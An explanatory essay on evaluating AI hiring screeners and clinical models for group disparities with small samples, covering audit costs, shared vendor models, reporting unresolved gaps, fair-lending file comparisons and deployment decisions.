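Cost is a more practical objection. A $20,000 audit would cost the employer $100 per applicant, while a company with 200,000 applicants would pay ten cents. Cutting the sample doesn't solve the problem, because smaller samples make the conclusions less reliable. Dietrich (2001), a working paper from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, gives this warning even though it describes sampling loan applications as one of the largest costs of an examination for discrimination. The cost is a good reason for a small employer not to commission its own audit, but it doesn't excuse the employer from counting its decisions by group. It also suggests that the vendor should pay for the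 audit, because one audit could serve many customers.

Noisy results can do harm if people act on them. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* trained models on German credit data in which almost no disparity could be distinguished from chance. When training strongly penalised every measured gap, a standard measure of prediction error rose from 0.53 to 0.69. This made the model useless, about the same as giving every applicant a 50% chance of being a good risk, to correct gaps that might not have existed. An employer could similarly replace a good screener because of one unlucky year, or advertise a non-significant result as proof of fairness. The remedy is to report the uncertainty. Skipping the evaluation can also create false reassurance, because people may assume that no reported problem means no problem.

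Finally, a vendor's evaluation is a good substitute for an employer's own only if it covers the same model version, prompt and threshold, and reports results for similar jobs. The vendor may already have tested the model with far more data and a better understanding of how it works, and repeating that work at every employer would be wasteful. But pymetrics, the hiring vendor discussed earlier, tried to remove disparities from each of its models, and researchers it funded found that training had constrained the seven models they inspected to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless found disparities affecting Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions they could test. An employer can use its own counts to check, with little effort, whether the vendor's results apply to it.

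### When 1,000 employers use the same model

The expected harm of 0.6 people a year is for one employer. If 1,000 similar employers use the same screener and the flaw is in the vendor's model, there is a 10% chance that it harms 6,000 people every year. If the flaw instead depends on each employer's own prompt, threshold or training examples, about 100 employers will probably have it, and it will harm about 600 people a year in total. The expected number of people harmed is 600 a year in both cases, but the two cases need different tests.

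| | Flaw in the shared model | Separate flaws at each employer |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed each year | 10% chance of 6,000, otherwise none | About 600, almost certainly |
| Gap in the merged records | 15 points or none | 1.5 points |
| Employers whose own z-test would flag a gap against group B in one year | About 410 if the flaw exists, 25 if not | About 60 |
| Who can find the flaw most cheaply | The vendor, with one evaluation | The vendor and employer together, for each setup |

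Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $20,000, always finds the flaw and leads to a repair. An employer acting alone would pay about $33,000 for each wrongful rejection it expects to prevent in the first year. If the flaw is in the shared model, the vendor would pay about $33 per rejection prevented, and the whole evaluation would cost $20 per customer. No single employer gains enough to justify paying for the evaluation, but it is worthwhile for all of them together. The vendor should therefore pay for it and include the cost in its price.

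If the flaws are in individual customers' setups, testing only the vendor's standard version could miss all of them. Selection rates in the merged records would be 40% and 38.5%, an impact ratio of 0.96. Separate $20,000 evaluations would again cost about $33,000 per person. But the vendor could run one set of test files through every customer's setup, as pymetrics did with 495 of its models. If each extra setup cost $100 to test, the total would be $120,000, or $200 per person. Employers choose the settings, so they could reasonably pay for the extra tests.

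The third row of the table gives small employers a reason to share even weak results. One significant result is ambiguous, but 410 significant results among 1,000 employers would be overwhelming evidence of a flaw they share.

Real vendors probably have both kinds of flaw. The disparities at pymetrics varied between positions, which suggests local causes, but 42 of its models served more than one company. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that small organisations may be especially likely to share a model because few can afford to build their own. Vendors can also share flaws. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the pymetrics study's researchers, proposes that the same people will fail in more places when systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model.

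The pymetrics records are consistent with that idea. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, more than expected if the models' decisions were independent. The researchers found no such excess in the earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies. They estimated that people who applied widely through pymetrics would need 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. This is partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad performance could affect many applications. The researchers couldn't measure how suitable the applicants were, so some of the repeated rejections may have been correct.

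Sharing a model doesn't necessarily harm more people overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) analyses a simplified market in which employers take turns hiring the best remaining candidate. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that in this kind of market, the runner-up for one job may get the next, even if every employer uses the same ranking. It also accepts that one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than many algorithms are to all share that bias, but points out that separate algorithms can exclude the group's members in other ways. The equal totals of 600 in the calculation above support that point. But unlike in the simplified market, an applicant who scores below a screener's fixed cut-off at one employer will fail at every other employer with the same model and settings, however many better candidates have already found jobs.

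### Reporting a disparity as unresolved

If a group is too small for a disparity to be certified, meaning that its confidence interval excludes zero, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating the question as unresolved. The evaluator should publish the raw gap, its confidence interval, the number of people in each group, and the power or minimum detectable disparity. For the employer, the report could read:

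> The screener advanced 64 of 160 applicants from group A and 10 of 40 from group B, a gap of 15 percentage points (95% interval: −0.4 to 30.4). With this many applicants, we could reliably detect only gaps of about 23 points or more. We don't yet know whether the screener disadvantages group B.

A simulation in the paper shows how often a real problem would still get this verdict. The researchers simulated a 15-point gap in true positive rates between small groups and a very large one. They could certify the gap in about 9% of runs when the small group had 5 people who merited the favourable decision, 52% when it had 30, and 95% when it had 120. If 16 of the employer's group B applicants are capable, its chance of certifying a gap of that size would be between 9% and 52%.

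When a test is inconclusive, the employer still has to decide whether the burden is to show that the model is fair or that it is unfair. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* compares an optimist, who presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who presumes the opposite. Suppose a model is correct for 32 of the 40 people in a group, or 80%. The optimist can claim an accuracy of up to 90%, because the data don't rule it out, while the pessimist can claim only 70%. With 4,000 people and the same observed accuracy, the two figures would be 81% and 79%. Collecting more data would therefore lower the accuracy that the optimist can claim, which gives a company a reason not to collect it.

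For the same reason, an "unresolved" result shouldn't become a permanent excuse. The employer should state when it will look again, which records it will add and what it will do in the meantime. If an alarm only prompts a recruiter to reread some files, the employer could also test at the 0.20 significance level, which would raise the chance of detecting a 15-point gap to about two thirds.

### Evidence about how the model makes decisions

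*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends examining the decision procedure itself when a small group may be suffering harm that statistical tests can't confirm. The evaluator looks at which features the model uses, how it combines them, how group membership could affect the outcome, and what the organisation has documented about its practices.

An employer can find some problems without any cases. If the screener automatically rejects anyone with a career gap longer than six months, the employer can read the rule, ask whether it predicts job performance, and consider which applicants are likely to have such gaps. A language model is harder to inspect because the employer can read the prompt but not the reasons for a decision, so the employer would have to test the features one at a time.

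Bank examiners have a well-developed method for comparing individual cases. The OCC's *Fair Lending*, a handbook for its examiners, advises them to concentrate on borderline applicants, because discrimination is more likely when someone is neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. Adapted to the employer, the method has four steps:

1. Set aside group B rejections with no comparable successful applicant, and group A applicants who were clearly strong enough to advance.
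2. Sort the remaining group B rejections by reason, such as too little experience, and find the applicant who came closest to meeting each requirement.
3. Look for group A applicants who advanced with qualifications no better than that person's.
4. Find out why the decisions differed, and check whether the explanation holds in other cases.

If there are too few similar applicants to compare, examiners can extend the review period. For business loans, they usually start with no more than ten rejections from the previous three months. Low volume doesn't excuse a suspicious case either. In its loan pricing instructions, the OCC tells examiners to treat even a single comparison that suggests unequal treatment as a potential violation.

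When using this method on an AI screener, the reviewer should look for rejected applicants in each group who are as good as successful applicants in the other, with names hidden where possible. Both kinds of case matter because a model that makes random mistakes will wrongly reject people from both groups. At 15 minutes a file, rereading all 126 rejections would take the employer about four working days a year. Because this covers every rejection, the year's count of wrongful rejections has no sampling error, although reviewers can make mistakes and may share the model's biases. *Anatomy of a Fair-lending Exam*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, concludes that statistics and file comparisons together provide a reasonably balanced and thorough approach.

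Overrides, in which a person reverses the model's decision, also deserve attention. The OCC advises examiners to focus on them when a bank uses a scoring system. Suppose recruiters reversed the rejections of 5 of the 96 rejected applicants from group A and none of the 30 from group B. If they reversed rejections at the same rate in both groups, they would still reverse none in group B in about a fifth of years, so the difference is weak evidence of bias. The recorded reasons may be more useful, for example if they show that recruiters excused missing qualifications only in group A.

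Under some assumptions, complaints can also reveal a disparity. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) presents a sequential test that compares a group's share of complaints with its share of the population. Suppose group B makes up 20% of applicants but at least 35% of complaints, which is at least 1.75 times its share of applicants. If group B files at most 25% more complaints per actual harm than applicants overall, its rate of harm must be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The complaints alone can't show whether that assumption about reporting is true.

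When Dai and colleagues replayed US reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, the betting version of their test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, although the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. The employer would probably wait years for 61 complaints, but a vendor could collect them from all its customers. The vendor would also need to record how many people each customer screened, because raw counts don't show whether a system is more harmful or just more widely used, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains. A lack of complaints isn't evidence of fairness either, because applicants often don't know that AI screened them, according to a statement by New York State's comptroller reposted on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

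### When a very limited evaluation is enough

Bank regulators already adjust the depth of an examination to the risk. A manual from the FDIC, another US bank regulator, lets examiners review fewer files where a bank's preventive measures cover the loans in question, but requires them to document why. An organisation that uses AI could follow the same principle. A very limited evaluation is easiest to defend when three conditions hold:

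- **The stakes are low.** A library that uses a model to recommend newsletters to 200 members can do little harm to any of them.
- **The decisions are reversible in practice.** An employer can reverse a rejection only if someone notices the mistake before the job is filled. A right to appeal gives little protection to applicants who don't know that a model rejected them.
- **There is strong evidence from comparable use.** The evidence should cover the same version and similar settings, and show how much results vary between sites.

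Strong outside evidence can outweigh an alarming local result. Suppose the vendor shows that true gaps at comparable employers average 1 point, with a standard deviation of 2. The employer's estimated gap then falls from 15 points to about 2, and the chance that the true gap exceeds 5 points is about 5%. That chance was about 70% with the weaker evidence used earlier, which had an average of 4 points and a standard deviation of 5.

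Even a very limited evaluation should include raw counts by group where the organisation can lawfully collect them, a check of the features the model uses, and a way for people to report problems. The organisation should also decide which events would trigger a fuller evaluation, such as a model update or a serious complaint.

### When inability to evaluate is a reason not to deploy

The pessimist's presumption is more appropriate when a mistake could be serious or permanent. Suppose a clinic has 30 patients a year, only five of them from a particular group, and wants a model to decide who needs an urgent scan. The vendor has no results for that group and doesn't allow probes, and no doctor will review the patients the model turns away. If the model misses disease in that group, the clinic has no good way to find out until one of those five patients is seriously ill, so it should not let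 the model make the decision.

One objection is that the clinic's doctors may be biased too, and 30 patients reveal no more about a doctor's bias than about a model's. Refusing to deploy a model can therefore leave a worse process in place. But an untested model isn't necessarily better, and a flaw in a widely used one could affect patients at many clinics. Independent evidence that the current process is worse can justify deploying the model with safeguards.

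The clinic can also run the model for a trial period while doctors continue to make the decisions without seeing its output. Barocas and colleagues note that evaluations before deployment can help determine whether a system is ready. The trial protects patients from the model's mistakes and lets the clinic learn what happened to some of the people the model would have turned away. An employer could run a similar trial to see how some of the applicants its screener would have rejected perform in interviews. A small trial can't prove that the model is fair, but one serious error may justify stopping.

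Buyers can avoid some of these problems by asking, before they sign a contract, for results by group and by site, permission to run probes, and notice of every update. A small organisation has too few cases to test the model itself. If a vendor refuses all three requests for a high-stakes use, the organisation has no other way to check the model and should choose another product or keep the decision with people.
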